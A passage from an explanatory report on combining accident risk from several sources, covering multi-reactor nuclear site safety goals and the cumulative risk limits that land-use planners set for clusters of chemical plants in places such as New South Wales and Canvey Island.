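The n² allows for the worst case, in which any of the n reactors can start an accident and every accident spreads to all n. For the two reactors at Surry, the risk of prompt death is 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, just inside the health goal of 5 × 10⁻⁷. For the two at Peach Bottom it is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than six times the goal. One Peach Bottom reactor exceeds the goal by a factor of three, so the site would miss it even without counting the second. Counting the second reactor does change the result for cancer deaths, where the risk is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶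 for each reactor, so one is within the goal of 2 × 10⁻⁶ but two exceed it. Nearly all of this risk comes from earthquakes, whose risk is hard to estimate.

The NRC nevertheless concluded that the risk from several reactors was not a serious concern in the United States, and a screening panel decided that no interim measures were needed. Yang thinks this conclusion may be acceptable for a country where most sites have no more than two reactors and relatively few people live nearby. It would be much less convincing at Kori in South Korea, which has eight reactors. The formula also assumes that two releases do no more than twice the harm of one. This may not hold for prompt deaths, which occur only above a certain dose. Two releases could together exceed that dose even if neither would alone.

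### From Seabrook to the debate of 2005

In the early 1980s, analysts assessed both reactors planned for the Seabrook site in New Hampshire together, from the first failure through to the effects on the public. The owners eventually built only one of them. The design shared few systems between the reactors, so it should have been a favourable case for judging each alone. Yang gives the results:

| What the analysts counted | Mean frequency |
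| --- | --- |
| Core damage at one reactor, assessed alone | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| Accidents that damage exactly one of the two cores | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per site-year |
| Accidents that damage both | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per site-year |
| Accidents that damage at least one | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ per site-year |

Doubling the figure for one reactor gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, slightly more than the site's 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, so adding the two reactors' frequencies gave a good estimate of how often the site would have an accident. But about 14 per cent of each reactor's core damage frequency came from accidents that also damaged the other core. According to Kim and colleagues, the analysts found that such an accident could have much worse consequences than two separate ones.

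After Three Mile Island, the NRC considered accidents involving several reactors, but dropped the subject at its commissioners' direction. The subject came up again when companies began to propose plants made up of many small reactors. In June 2003 the commissioners asked their staff for options for how such designs should account for the combined risk of all their reactors. The risk analyst K. N. Fleming argued in *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2005) that the debate was paying too little attention to accidents involving more than one core. He wanted the NRC to apply its health goals to the site as a whole. He pointed out that an accident at one reactor could make the control rooms of the others unsafe to stay in.

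In 2005 the staff proposed a compromise. All new reactors at a site would together have to meet the health goals, but the existing reactors there would not count, even if they already exceeded the goals. The advisory committee objected in *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing*, a letter from its chairman (Wallis, 2005). The committee argued that since the goals protect individuals who live near a site, the logical course was to combine the risk from every reactor there. If a site already exceeded the goals, the NRC should not allow a new reactor on it. The committee would not have required a check of sites where nobody planned to build, because the NRC already considered their protection adequate.

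Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, dissented. They regarded the health goals as something to aim for, and thought it a mistake to make such a strict standard a minimum requirement. They also doubted that anyone could do the calculation properly, because analysts accounted for fires, earthquakes and shutdown periods only crudely. They found it remarkable that their colleagues would accept any number of old reactors at a site but would not accept an old reactor next to a safer new one.

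An example supports the last objection. Suppose two old reactors each expose a neighbour to a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, for a total of 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the goal. A new reactor with a tenth of the risk of an old one would add 5 per cent to the total. The committee's rule would forbid the new reactor but let the two old ones keep running. If the owner planned to close one old reactor when the new one opened, the total would drop to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the site would meet the goal. A site limit therefore needs to account for planned closures, or it may block changes that make the site safer.

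The committee disagreed about a proposed plant with eight small reactors, which engineers call modules. Some members wanted to apply a core damage limit of 10⁻⁵ a year to the whole plant, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ for each module if divided equally. Others would have given each module the full 10⁻⁵, so the plant could reach 8 × 10⁻⁵. They argued that a module could be small enough that even the worst accident would not release a large amount of radioactive material. They accepted that this depended on properly addressing failures that spread between modules or affect several at once.

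### Measures for a whole site

The Fukushima accident, in which three reactor cores melted at one site, made these questions urgent. NEA's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021), from the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, describes how experts then asked whether assessments of single reactors were still sufficient. They needed new measures, counted per site-year instead of per reactor-year. Three are especially important:

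- Site core damage frequency counts accidents that damage at least one core.
- Multi-unit core damage frequency counts only accidents that damage two or more.
- Site release frequency counts accidents that release more than a given amount of radioactive material, from any source or combination of sources at the site.

Site core damage frequency is the easiest measure to compare with existing limits, but it counts an accident at six reactors the same as an accident at one. As with the twenty chemical plants, reactors that can only fail together look safer by this measure than reactors that fail independently. A regulator who limits site core damage frequency therefore also needs a stricter limit on accidents that damage several reactors at once, or a measure of the harm such accidents do.

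Calculating release frequency separately for each reactor creates a similar problem. Several countries define a large release as more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance that can force people to leave their homes for years. If one earthquake made two reactors release 60 terabecquerels each, neither release would count as large, but the site would have released 120. The harm depends on this combined amount. Adding up the two reactors' large-release frequencies would miss the accident, so the sum is not an upper bound on the site's large-release frequency.

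A full site measure also includes the pools where operators store used fuel, so a site with three reactors has at least six sources. Kim and colleagues say that a pool can hold three or more times as much radioactive material as a reactor core, and that the building around it is much weaker than the containment around a reactor. A regulator who counts only cores may therefore leave out some of the worst possible releases.

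### How analysts assess several reactors together

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published two guides to these assessments. Its Safety Reports No. 96 builds on existing models of single reactors, and the IAEA describes it as the first attempt to extend the standard process to several. No. 110, IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023), gives a more detailed method and includes case studies from six countries. Yang and Kim and colleagues describe the main tasks in such an assessment, which go roughly like this:

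1. Analysts decide which reactors, fuel stores and measures to include. Distance is one consideration, since some reactors at Kori are several kilometres apart.
2. They separate events that start at one reactor from events that affect several, such as an earthquake or a regional power cut.
3. They join the single-reactor models and add the connections between them. These include shared equipment, identical components, closeness, and common staff or procedures.
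4. They calculate how often each combination of cores would be damaged. Three reactors have seven possible combinations and six have 63.
5. They estimate how much radioactive material each source would release, and when.
6. They estimate doses and deaths, and compare the results with a limit if the regulator has set one.

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of reactors. Yang gives the example of ten reactors with fifty accident sequences each, which produce 50¹⁰ combinations, or about 100 million billion. Existing software can't handle such a model, so analysts have to leave out rare combinations or simplify. Simplifying can make the result far too pessimistic, for example if analysts assume that identical pumps at every reactor shake equally hard in an earthquake and all fail together. Instruments at Fukushima recorded clearly different shaking at reactors on the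 same site.

The IAEA's newer guide covers the steps up to core damage in detail, but gives only principles for releases and possible next steps for health effects. This is a problem for anyone applying a health goal to a site, because the later steps matter most there. Yang recommends concentrating on core damage and containment failure for now. He considers finding ways to reduce the risk more important than calculating the exact total. That makes sense for an operator deciding where to put backup generators, but a regulator needs an estimate of the total risk to enforce a site limit.

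The largest American trial is an NRC study of Units 1 and 2 at Vogtle in Georgia. By July 2026 the NRC had published drafts of every part, covering single reactors, fuel pools, dry fuel storage and the site as a whole. Because time and resources were limited, the staff treated the site part as a demonstration of the method. The study does not cover the two newer reactors now operating at Vogtle.

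### What regulators require

Most national figures still apply to single reactors, despite the work on site measures. Gordon and colleagues list these figures for more than twenty countries. A core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year is a common benchmark, especially for new reactors. Many countries accept 10⁻⁴ for existing reactors, while the Netherlands sets 10⁻⁶ for both new and existing ones. Regulators in Belgium, Germany and Spain set no figure. The table compares four countries whose positions on sites differ.

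| Country | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Yearly risk to the public | Reactor or site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cancer | Reactor, under the NRC's decision in the 1980s |
| Canada | 10⁻⁴ for existing reactors, 10⁻⁵ for new ones | None listed | Reactor, but operators must also assess the reactors together |
| South Korea | 10⁻⁴ for existing reactors, 10⁻⁵ for new ones | 5 × 10⁻⁷ for early death, 10⁻⁶ for later death | Reactor |
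| United Kingdom | None listed | 10⁻⁴ for death, with an objective of 10⁻⁶ | Site |

Britain comes closest to a site limit. Besides its figures for individual risk, its regulator has a target of 10⁻⁵ a year for accidents that kill a hundred people, with an objective of 10⁻⁷. Gordon, who works for the regulator, and his colleagues say that both apply to the whole site. Separate targets for the radiation dose from accidents apply to each facility, so an operator has to consider both the site and each facility. Accidents that give the highest doses should happen at a single facility no more than once in 10,000 years, with an objective of once in a million years.

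New British facilities should at least meet the higher figures, and once a site reaches the objectives, the regulator generally stops pursuing further improvements. Gordon and colleagues describe the numbers as targets that inform decisions, so a British site can exceed one without automatically breaking a rule. Berg describes a stricter system, in which British operators must demonstrate compliance. The target for the site stays the same however many reactors the operator builds there.

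In 2014, Canada introduced the world's first requirement to assess the risk from several reactors together, according to Yang. Canada had good reason to do this because its reactors share important equipment. The Pickering and Bruce sites have eight reactors each. Several Canadian reactors share a vacuum building, a large structure that relieves pressure in a reactor building after an accident by drawing off steam. If several of these reactors had severe accidents at once, they would all depend on the same one. Some reactors also share a main control room, so contamination from one accident could hamper the operators of undamaged reactors.

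The operators of Canadian-designed reactors outlined a method for whole sites in response, also in 2014. Kim and colleagues report that it included health goals, a site core damage frequency, a site limit on large releases, and the aim of practically ruling out accidents that would cause large-scale disruption to society. The operators acknowledged that some risks, such as those from a poor safety culture, don't fit into the calculation, and proposed to complement it with accident guidelines and portable emergency equipment. The Canadian figures in Gordon and colleagues' survey still apply to single reactors. Canada therefore requires operators to study how reactors affect one another but sets no national numerical limit for the whole site.

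South Korea has some of the world's most crowded nuclear sites. In 2017 Kim and colleagues expected that each of the country's four sites would soon hold six to ten reactors. Korean researchers have modelled a six-reactor site, but the official health goals still apply to each reactor separately. Kim and Kim calculate that 0.1 per cent of the Korean risk of accidental death is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If six reactors each just met the official figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, someone living close to all of them would face a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about 0.5 per cent of the risk from other accidents.

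### What limit should a site with six reactors have?

Suppose a regulator is setting a limit for a site with six new reactors. Each has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year and a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁶, which are the IAEA's figures for new plants. The regulator could divide the old limit for one reactor among all six, multiply it by six, or work out a new limit from the health goals. The table shows the results for core damage.

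| Method | Limit for the site | Equal share for each reactor | Result for the six reactors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divide the limit for one reactor | 10⁻⁵ | about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Six times too high |
| Multiply it by six | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | Exactly at the limit |
| Use the American health goals | about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | About a third of the limit |

Dividing the old limit among a site's reactors gives neighbours the same protection however many there are, but each reactor's share shrinks as more are added. A seventh reactor would reduce the share to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the operator would have to improve six reactors that previously complied. A company could avoid this by building the seventh on a new site, which would spread the risk to other people without reducing the total. The method also assumes that the limit for one reactor was already the most risk a neighbour should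 accept. That assumption has no basis if regulators chose the limit because it was technically achievable.

Setting the site limit at six times the reactor limit avoids these problems because it changes almost nothing. By the union bound, six reactors that each meet their own limit also meet the site limit. The site limit matters only if the separate assessments were incomplete, for example because they ignored accidents that spread from a neighbouring reactor, or if it lets a safer reactor offset a riskier one. It adds no further protection against accidents that damage several cores.

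The figure based on health goals comes from the chances of death that Kim and Kim use. The goal for prompt death is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and a large early release has a 0.03 chance of killing a given neighbour, so the whole site may have about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ such releases a year. If a tenth of core damage accidents lead to one, as in this example, the limit on core damage is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The goal for cancer would allow 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the goal for prompt death sets the limit. The six reactors would together put a neighbour at a risk of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, well below the goal. Six older reactors with ten times the accident frequencies would create a risk 3.6 times the goal.

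This method follows most directly from the reason for having a limit, but the result depends heavily on what the regulator counts as harm. The American goals cover one person's risk of death but not contaminated land or the total number of deaths, and some members of the 2005 committee wanted a separate limit on such losses to society. The same site gets a different result under the British target for accidents with a hundred deaths. If every large early release killed at least a hundred people, six reactors would cause such accidents at a frequency of up to 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is within the British figure of 10⁻⁵ but sixty times the British objective.

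The calculation can also understate the risk, because it uses the same chance of death for every release, although an accident at several reactors could be much deadlier. It can overstate the risk by assuming that the neighbour lives within a mile of all six reactors, which may be impossible at a large site. Analysts need the later steps of a full site assessment to correct either error.

For a site with reactors of different ages, Yang suggests controlling the total by choosing which reactors to open and close. If each new generation is ten times safer, the oldest reactors account for most of the risk. A site with two reactors at 10⁻⁴ and four at 10⁻⁵ has a summed core damage frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Closing one old reactor removes as much risk as ten new ones would add. A regulator with a site limit could therefore approve new reactors on condition that an old one closes by a certain date.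 However, the total would rise again as the site filled with reactors of the same generation.

### Plants with many small reactors

Small modular reactors make it harder to avoid choosing between a limit for each reactor and one for the whole site, because developers design them to operate in groups. Kim and colleagues cite NuScale's design, which combines up to twelve modules. If each module had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵, the total for twelve would be up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than the NRC's figure for one large existing reactor. If the whole plant had to meet 10⁻⁵, each module's equal share would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷. An NRC working group that began in 2012 led to a draft requirement for developers to systematically address accidents involving several modules, but the draft set no numerical limit.

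Counting each module as a full reactor can overstate the modules' risk. Suppose twelve modules together hold as much fuel as one large reactor, and each has the same core damage frequency as the large one. The modular plant would have twelve times as many accidents, but a typical accident would involve a twelfth of the fuel. If the same fraction of the fuel's radioactive material escaped each time, both plants would have the same average release per year. The modular plant might even be safer, because a small accident could leave the surrounding land usable, but it would lose that advantage if one cause damaged all twelve modules.

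The advisory committee's trial goals of 1980 avoided the problem of counting reactors by limiting deaths among the public as a whole per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what one large reactor generates in a year. The committee proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths for that amount and a goal of fewer than two. It had estimated that pollution from a coal plant with the same output would kill between 10 and 200 people. Under such a rule, twelve modules would share the allowance of the large reactor they replace, and a developer could not get a larger allowance by dividing a plant into more units. But the permitted risk would still grow with the site's output, so the rule would not protect people who live near a very large plant.

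The NRC has moved towards measuring harm to the public directly. Its proposed licensing rules for new types of reactor, known as Part 53, included a requirement for what the Nuclear Innovation Alliance calls a comprehensive risk metric, or a substitute for one. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), by the Alliance, an American group that promotes advanced reactors, describes the requirement as a departure from earlier practice. In July 2026 Gordon and colleagues reported that the NRC had since adopted an approach that works for any type of reactor and measures consequences for people outside the plant.

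Measures of this kind suit a site limit better than core damage frequency does, because they can include accidents at one module, at several, or in a fuel pool. But the result still depends on which sources the regulator tells the developer to include. If a company puts twelve modules next to two old reactors, the question from 2005 matters as much as before. The company could show that its modules meet the health goals on their own, even though people nearby also face the risk from the old reactors.

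## Land-use planning: adding up the risk from neighbouring plants

Planners who decide where chemical plants and houses may go can limit the total risk at a location, rather than the risk from each plant. Every dangerous plant nearby then counts towards the limit, whoever owns it. Nuclear regulators have debated a similar site limit since the 1980s, but a chemical cluster can have dozens of owners, who often store different substances and have no reason to share their data.

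### From accidents to a line on a map

To draw a risk contour, analysts lay a grid over the map and calculate the individual risk at each point. They list the accidents at each plant that could kill someone outside its fence. For each accident they estimate how often it happens and how likely it is to kill a person at the grid point. They multiply the two numbers, then add up the results:

risk at a point = sum, over all plants and all their accidents, of (frequency of the accident × chance that it kills a person at that point).

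Suppose a house stands several hundred metres from plant A, which could have three kinds of serious accident.

| Accident at plant A | Frequency per year | Chance of death at the house | Yearly risk at the house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire in a storage tank | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Release of toxic gas | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 3 in 10 million |
| Explosion of a vapour cloud | 1 in 500,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
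| All three | | | 4 in 10 million |

The figure of 0.03 for toxic gas assumes that the wind blows towards the house a tenth of the time and that the cloud then has a 30 per cent chance of killing someone there. The tank fire is the most frequent accident, but its heat doesn't reach the house. Beside the tank, the fire could be the largest part of the risk.

Now suppose that plants B and C expose the same house to risks of 5 and 3 in 10 million a year. The total is 12 in 10 million, or 1.2 in a million. Each plant alone is within a limit of one in a million, but together they exceed it by 20 per cent.

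A planner who overlaid the three plants' separate maps would miss this, because the house is outside every plant's one-in-a-million contour and so looks acceptable on each map. Analysts have to add the risks at each grid point before drawing the contour. The combined contour encloses the three separate ones and some ground between them, where several smaller risks add up to more than one in a million. A planner therefore needs the figures behind each company's map, or enough data to recalculate them.

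### The New South Wales limits

New South Wales, Australia, has one of the most fully described systems of this kind. The NSW Department of Planning's *Risk Criteria for Land Use Safety Planning* (2011) sets different risk limits for different land uses, and planners apply them both to new plants and to new buildings near existing plants.

| Use of the land | Highest individual risk of death, per million per year |
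| --- | --- |
| Hospitals, schools, child care, housing for old people | 0.5 |
| Houses, hotels, tourist resorts | 1 |
| Shops, offices, restaurants, entertainment | 5 |
| Sports grounds and active open space | 10 |
| Industrial sites | 50 |

The limit for housing assumes that residents are at home all day, every day. Shops and sports grounds have higher limits because people come and go and can usually get away quickly. The limit for hospitals and schools is half the housing limit because patients and schoolchildren are less able to escape. The housing limit equals the earlier Danish recommendation. A risk at that level would add only about 1 per cent to a child's yearly risk of death, according to the British figures that the department cites.

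The department treats these numbers as targets and prefers assumptions that overestimate the risk. It expects a good justification for any large departure from the targets. According to the NSW Department of Planning's *Land Use Safety Planning* (2011), the state classes a proposed plant that exceeds the limits as hazardous industry, which may not be permitted in most industrial zones.

### Why add the risks at all?

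A limit meant to protect neighbours has to apply to the combined risk from all plants within range, because neighbours are exposed to all of them. In the third edition of its guiding principles on chemical accidents, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises authorities to consider the cumulative risk to the community from all hazardous installations nearby. It warns that piecemeal development can unintentionally raise the overall risk.

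Adding up the risks also helps authorities decide where to spend money. Four United Nations bodies began promoting area-wide studies in 1986, after a series of major industrial accidents. Their *Guidelines for integrated risk assessment and management in large industrial areas* (IAEA, 1998) describes most earlier efforts as piecemeal, with some plants well equipped to manage hazards and others not. An authority that compares all the plants together can focus on those where its effort would reduce risk most.

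The OECD doesn't give a numerical limit. It says that concentrating plants in one place is sometimes safer and sometimes not. A limit on individual risk tends to encourage spreading them out. If plants A, B and C moved to three different towns, a house at the same distance from any one of them would be within the limit. But moving them could spread the risk to other people without reducing the total, as with moving a reactor to a new site.

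### Canvey Island, Botany and Port Kembla

An early study of this kind covered Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. According to GlobalSpec's extract from the engineering handbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, it was the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in Britain. It began with a dispute over whether to withdraw planning permission for another refinery. The local MP told parliament in 1978 (Hansard) that a public inquiry in early 1975 had recommended withdrawing the permission and having experts investigate all the risks to residents, from existing plants and proposed refineries together. He complained that this investigation gave the government an excuse to put off a decision about the refinery.

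Ministers asked for the study in 1976, and the employment secretary announced its publication in June 1978 (Hansard, 1978). The team had to determine the overall risks from "any possible major interactions between existing or proposed installations", according to the terms of reference a minister quoted a month later (Hansard, 1978).

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then advised the local council not to allow further housing developments within about a kilometre of each hazardous installation. As a minister explained in Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock*, nothing in HSE's report supported removing the homes already inside that distance, and the council planned to let owners rebuild or fill gaps between houses. HSE didn't object. Between the report and October 1981, according to Hansard (1981), HSE served three enforcement notices, all on a single installation, and brought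 one prosecution. The housing advice kept the number of people at risk from growing quickly, but it didn't make the plants safer for those already living nearby.

The New South Wales government began a similar investigation in March 1980, at Port Botany and the industrial district of Botany and Randwick in Sydney. Residents and local councils were worried about the growing number of hazardous plants. The area covered about 600 hectares, and 8,000 people lived within a kilometre of it. Officials surveyed more than 50 companies and found over 430,000 tonnes of flammable liquids and nearly 22,000 tonnes of toxic materials. They calculated the risk from each installation separately and then combined the results.

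ICI's petrochemical complex was the largest single source of potential hazards, and its fence was as little as 20 metres from some houses. But several much smaller plants exposed nearby homes to a risk of more than one in a million on their own. Two of these were fuel depots that exposed some residential streets to a risk of more than ten in a million. The officials attributed one depot's high risk mainly to its closeness to housing. Assessing each depot separately would have revealed these problems. Adding up the risks is most useful further away, where no single plant exceeds the limit but several may do so together.

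A more recent study by the consultancy Arriscar, the *Port Kembla Land Use Safety Study* (2023), covered existing, approved and proposed facilities at Port Kembla, south of Sydney. It reports that companies had assessed some facilities individually, but nobody had assessed the industrial facilities together. The state's planning department wanted to know whether it could allow new bulk-liquid storage tanks through a simplified approval process. Arriscar calculated contours for the combined risk and compared them with the state's limits.

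Of the five facilities that contributed most to the risk, only one, run by a grain company, was already operating. A liquefied natural gas terminal was under construction, two facilities had approval but hadn't started construction, and a power station was awaiting approval. If Arriscar had studied only the facilities operating in 2023, it would have missed the other four.

The combined risk met all the state's numerical limits. Arriscar recommended the simplified process for most of the port, but not near the port authority's office or two berths that cruise ships had used. It found the estimated risk at one entrance to the port too high for shops and offices, and suggested controlling commercial uses and dense development there.

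An important gap in the study is that it excluded the large steelworks next to the port. Arriscar acknowledges that the steelworks may add to the total risk but notes that the contours from the other facilities don't extend far into it. That helps in judging the safety of steelworkers, but it doesn't show how much risk the steelworks adds for people living nearby.

### New plants, new houses and old plants

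Under the New South Wales guidelines, the risk from a new hazardous plant in an existing cluster must not exceed one in a million, and planners must also consider the cumulative risk. Plant C, which poses a risk of 0.3 in a million at the example house, would pass the first test. But if A and B were already there, only 0.1 in a million would remain under a cumulative limit of one in a million. The owner of C would have to reduce the plant's risk at the house by two-thirds, choose a site further away or give up the project.

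Planners can build on an earlier study of an area when they assess a new facility there. The *Port Botany Expansion EIS*, an environmental impact statement for a proposed container terminal at Port Botany, took account of the findings of a 1996 study of the whole port. It also considered the combined effect of the new terminal and the planned upgrade of an existing one, using a risk model that consultants had already built for the existing terminal.

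The guidelines are inconsistent about clusters that are already too dangerous. In one place they say planners should refuse further hazardous developments that "add significantly" to a high existing risk. Elsewhere they say further development should add no risk at all. The stricter version could keep out a very safe new plant while much more dangerous old ones kept operating, an objection that two members of the American advisory committee raised in 2005 about nuclear sites.

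The department is also more lenient with old plants. It says they should ideally meet the same limits around housing as new ones, but accepts that this may not be possible. It calls for safety reviews and risk reduction at plants where the individual risk exceeds ten in a million. Someone already living near a cluster may therefore face up to ten times the limit for new development before this requirement applies. The department justifies this by saying that standards for technology and location are tighter now than when companies built the old plants, which explains why those plants are more dangerous but does not make their neighbours any safer.

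The rules for new housing near existing plants depend on the risk at the place:

- Above 0.5 in a million, there should be no more schools, hospitals or similar buildings.
- Between one and ten in a million, more housing may be appropriate if protective measures bring the risk below one in a million.
- Above ten in a million, there should be no more housing, even if protective measures would bring the risk down.

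Planning can become complicated where several kinds of land use meet. The *Review of Planning Controls* (2018) identified 20 areas around Denison Street, beside the old ICI site, that needed their own controls, partly because the district had nine land-use zones and partly because the main source of risk varied from place to place.

### Who pays, who supplies the data and who must cut?

Different parties have taken responsibility for the studies in New South Wales. The state commissioned the one at Port Kembla. At Newcastle, the port operator, which holds a 98-year lease, commissioned the study, hoping it would make approvals more efficient (Port of Newcastle, 2017). At Botany Industrial Park, a 73-hectare chemical complex, the four companies that share the site have to assess it as a whole. This became a condition when the site was subdivided in 1998, according to the NSW Department of Planning,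 Industry & Environment's *Results of Botany Industrial Park Risk Assessment* (2020).

Making the companies responsible for adding up the risk seems fairest, because they create it. This is easiest when they share a site and the state can impose a condition before they divide it. Companies that arrived at a port separately over many decades may never have agreed to a joint study. A port operator can commission one for all of them, but it also has a commercial interest in finding room for more tenants.

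The OECD says that public authorities should carry out or commission the risk assessment and companies should supply the necessary information. At Port Kembla, Arriscar sent the companies a questionnaire about their site layouts, stocks of dangerous goods and safety systems. Most of them answered in confidence, so Arriscar's published overview gives the total risk without the details residents would need to check it.

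Companies may also be unable or unwilling to provide good records. In the Botany study, some didn't answer the survey, so officials had to use the government's licensing records instead. One refinery said it had had about 20 fires or explosions in 30 years and that the fire brigade had attended every time, but the fire authorities could report only one. Officials mostly used general failure rates, drawn from similar plants elsewhere and from published data. A company that thought its own equipment was significantly better had to show this with a detailed study. This rule was sensible because the company had the information and an incentive to produce it.

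The large differences between analysts that Duijm reported matter more when the sum of several plants' risks determines who may build. In the example, a new analysis that halved plant A's contribution from 4 to 2 in 10 million would bring the total down to exactly one in a million, and plant C could then go ahead even though nothing at plant A had changed. Arriscar did the analysis for every plant, which makes the contributions easier to compare but, like the uniform Dutch method, leaves any error shared by all the analyses in the total.

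When the total exceeds the limit, someone also has to decide which companies must reduce their risk. If the risk from existing plants is above ten in a million, the New South Wales guidelines call for a target for the whole area, without specifying how the plants should share the reduction. The table shows three ways to bring the risk at the house back to one in a million. The figures are chances in 10 million per year.

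| Rule | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any reduction | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| The newest plant, C, makes the whole cut | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| The largest contributor, B, makes it | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Every plant cuts its risk by a sixth | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 10 |

Requiring the newest plant to make the cut protects companies that invested earlier under the existing rules, but gives them no reason to make their plants safer. An equal percentage cut can waste money if one company could make the whole reduction cheaply, even though it sounds fair. The cheapest solution might be for C to pay for better equipment at A, but neither company has to agree, and A would be revealing to a possible competitor how dangerous its plant is.

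The largest source of risk may differ from place to place. At one Botany fuel depot with 29 tanks, filling road tankers accounted for 95.5 per cent of the risk inside the fence, while the storage tanks contributed almost nothing. Outside the fence, fires in those tanks contributed most. A regulator would therefore make different changes to protect residents than to protect workers. In a large cluster, a similar conflict can arise between residents on opposite sides.

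### Adding up the risk of large accidents

Risk contours don't depend on the number of people present, so a location with a risk of four in a million is within the limit for shops whether ten people or ten thousand visit it. Planners therefore also need a societal risk (F-N) curve for the whole cluster.

Analysts combine the curves from several plants by adding up, for each number of deaths, the frequencies of accidents at least that deadly at each plant. Suppose the frequencies of accidents that kill ten or more people at three plants are 6, 5 and 4 in a million a year. Each is within the Dutch limit for one plant, 10 in a million a year, but the combined frequency is 15 in a million a year.

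Combining the curves matters even if the plants are too far apart for their individual risks to overlap. If the three plants stood on different sides of a large town, adding their risks at each point on the map might change almost nothing. Every house could be within the limit, but the town as a whole would still be exposed to large accidents at all three plants. Adding the curves leaves out accidents that spread from one plant to another and kill more people than an accident at either plant alone would have.

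The combined curve also depends on which area planners include. Including a distant plant does not change the individual risk at a house, but it raises the societal risk curve, so a study of a whole country would produce a much higher curve than a study of one port. A regulator who sets a limit for combined societal risk must therefore specify the area it covers.

New South Wales divides its societal risk diagram into three bands. Planners normally consider risks in the lowest band negligible and those in the highest intolerable. In the middle band, companies must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The department calls these bands provisional and does not treat them as a firm requirement. At Port Kembla, the combined curve was mostly in the middle band for accidents that would kill up to about 45 people, and in the lowest band for deadlier ones.

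Cruise ships could change this result, though none were scheduled to visit when Arriscar did its study. The study found that explosions at new fuel or gas stores could kill people several hundred metres away. A ship carrying thousands of people would make such an accident much worse without changing the risk at any point on the map. Arriscar therefore recommended excluding the area near the berths from the simplified approvals and reviewing the study if cruise ships returned.

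A research report for HSE on large petroleum depots argued that planners wouldn't need a separate limit on societal risk if they strictly controlled individual risk close to a depot. It proposed that HSE should advise against all normally occupied buildings within 150 metres. This would be much simpler than counting everyone nearby. But it works only if the most serious risk stays close to the depot, and Arriscar's concern about the cruise ships was that an explosion could reach further.

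### When houses use up the limit

Societal risk can rise even if a plant never changes, if more people move nearby. *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source* (Schaerlaekens and Derbaix, 2022), written by two Flemish government officials, gives the example of Toulouse. A chemical plant there moved four times between 1675 and the First World War to get away from the growing city. After the war the plants stopped moving, and the city grew towards them. In 2001 an accident at the AZF chemical plant caused a disaster.

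Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, sets a fixed limit on the societal risk from each plant. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix compare the limit to a bucket that slowly fills as people move into the area. Planners find it difficult to refuse a new building while there is still room, but once the bucket is full they have to refuse even a small one that would add much less risk than buildings they approved earlier. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix warn that this can start a rush to build before the limit is reached.

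Such a limit can also change suddenly, and land may become available again if a company improves its plant or just recalculates the risk. Planners need an indisputable count of the people nearby, which Flanders doesn't have. They can also create some room under the limit through an agreement that neighbouring companies will exchange safety information with the plant, because the societal risk calculation then leaves out those companies' workers. Better information may help some workers escape, but leaving all of them out lowers the calculated risk by more than the real risk.

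Schaerlaekens and Derbaix accept that this limit, like other per-plant limits, doesn't cap the total risk. They expect population growth around existing plants to add more risk than new plants do. This may be true in a crowded region like Flanders, but not at Port Kembla, where four of the five main contributors to individual risk were not yet operating.

Britain deliberately avoids setting a fixed total risk that new developments use up. HSE advises on each proposed building case by case, based on the individual risk and the kind of people who would use the building. New South Wales looks at how much a large new development would add to societal risk. Both can approve useful projects that Flanders would have to refuse. But many small additions can eventually raise a plant's societal risk above the level at which it would have been refused permission to open.

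Schaerlaekens and Derbaix consider Hong Kong's approach the most correct in principle. A company that wants to open a hazardous plant there must submit a hazard assessment and a planning study of present and future uses of the surrounding land. The study's recommendations can include rezoning the land to limit its population, changing existing public housing or building protective barriers. Officials thus weigh the value of the plant against that of the buildings it would rule out before either exists. To do this, they must predict how a district will develop over many years. The approach helps little in places like Botany, where houses and plants are already side by side.

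## A cap on each source and a higher limit on the sum

If a regulator limits only the combined risk at a place, the first large plant can use up the whole allowance. Some regulators therefore set both a total limit and a lower cap on each source. If the total limit is 10 units and the cap is 2, it takes at least five sources to reach the total.

The regulator doesn't have to predict how many sources there will be, but five early plants at the cap would use up the total limit and leave no room for a sixth. The room left for unforeseen sources depends on how high the cap is, how close existing sources come to it and whether anyone checks the sum.

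### Why the radiation cap isn't the total divided by a count

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose advice most national rules follow. In 2007 it recommended that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for harm to the body. This total, called the dose limit, excludes natural background radiation and a patient's own medical treatment.

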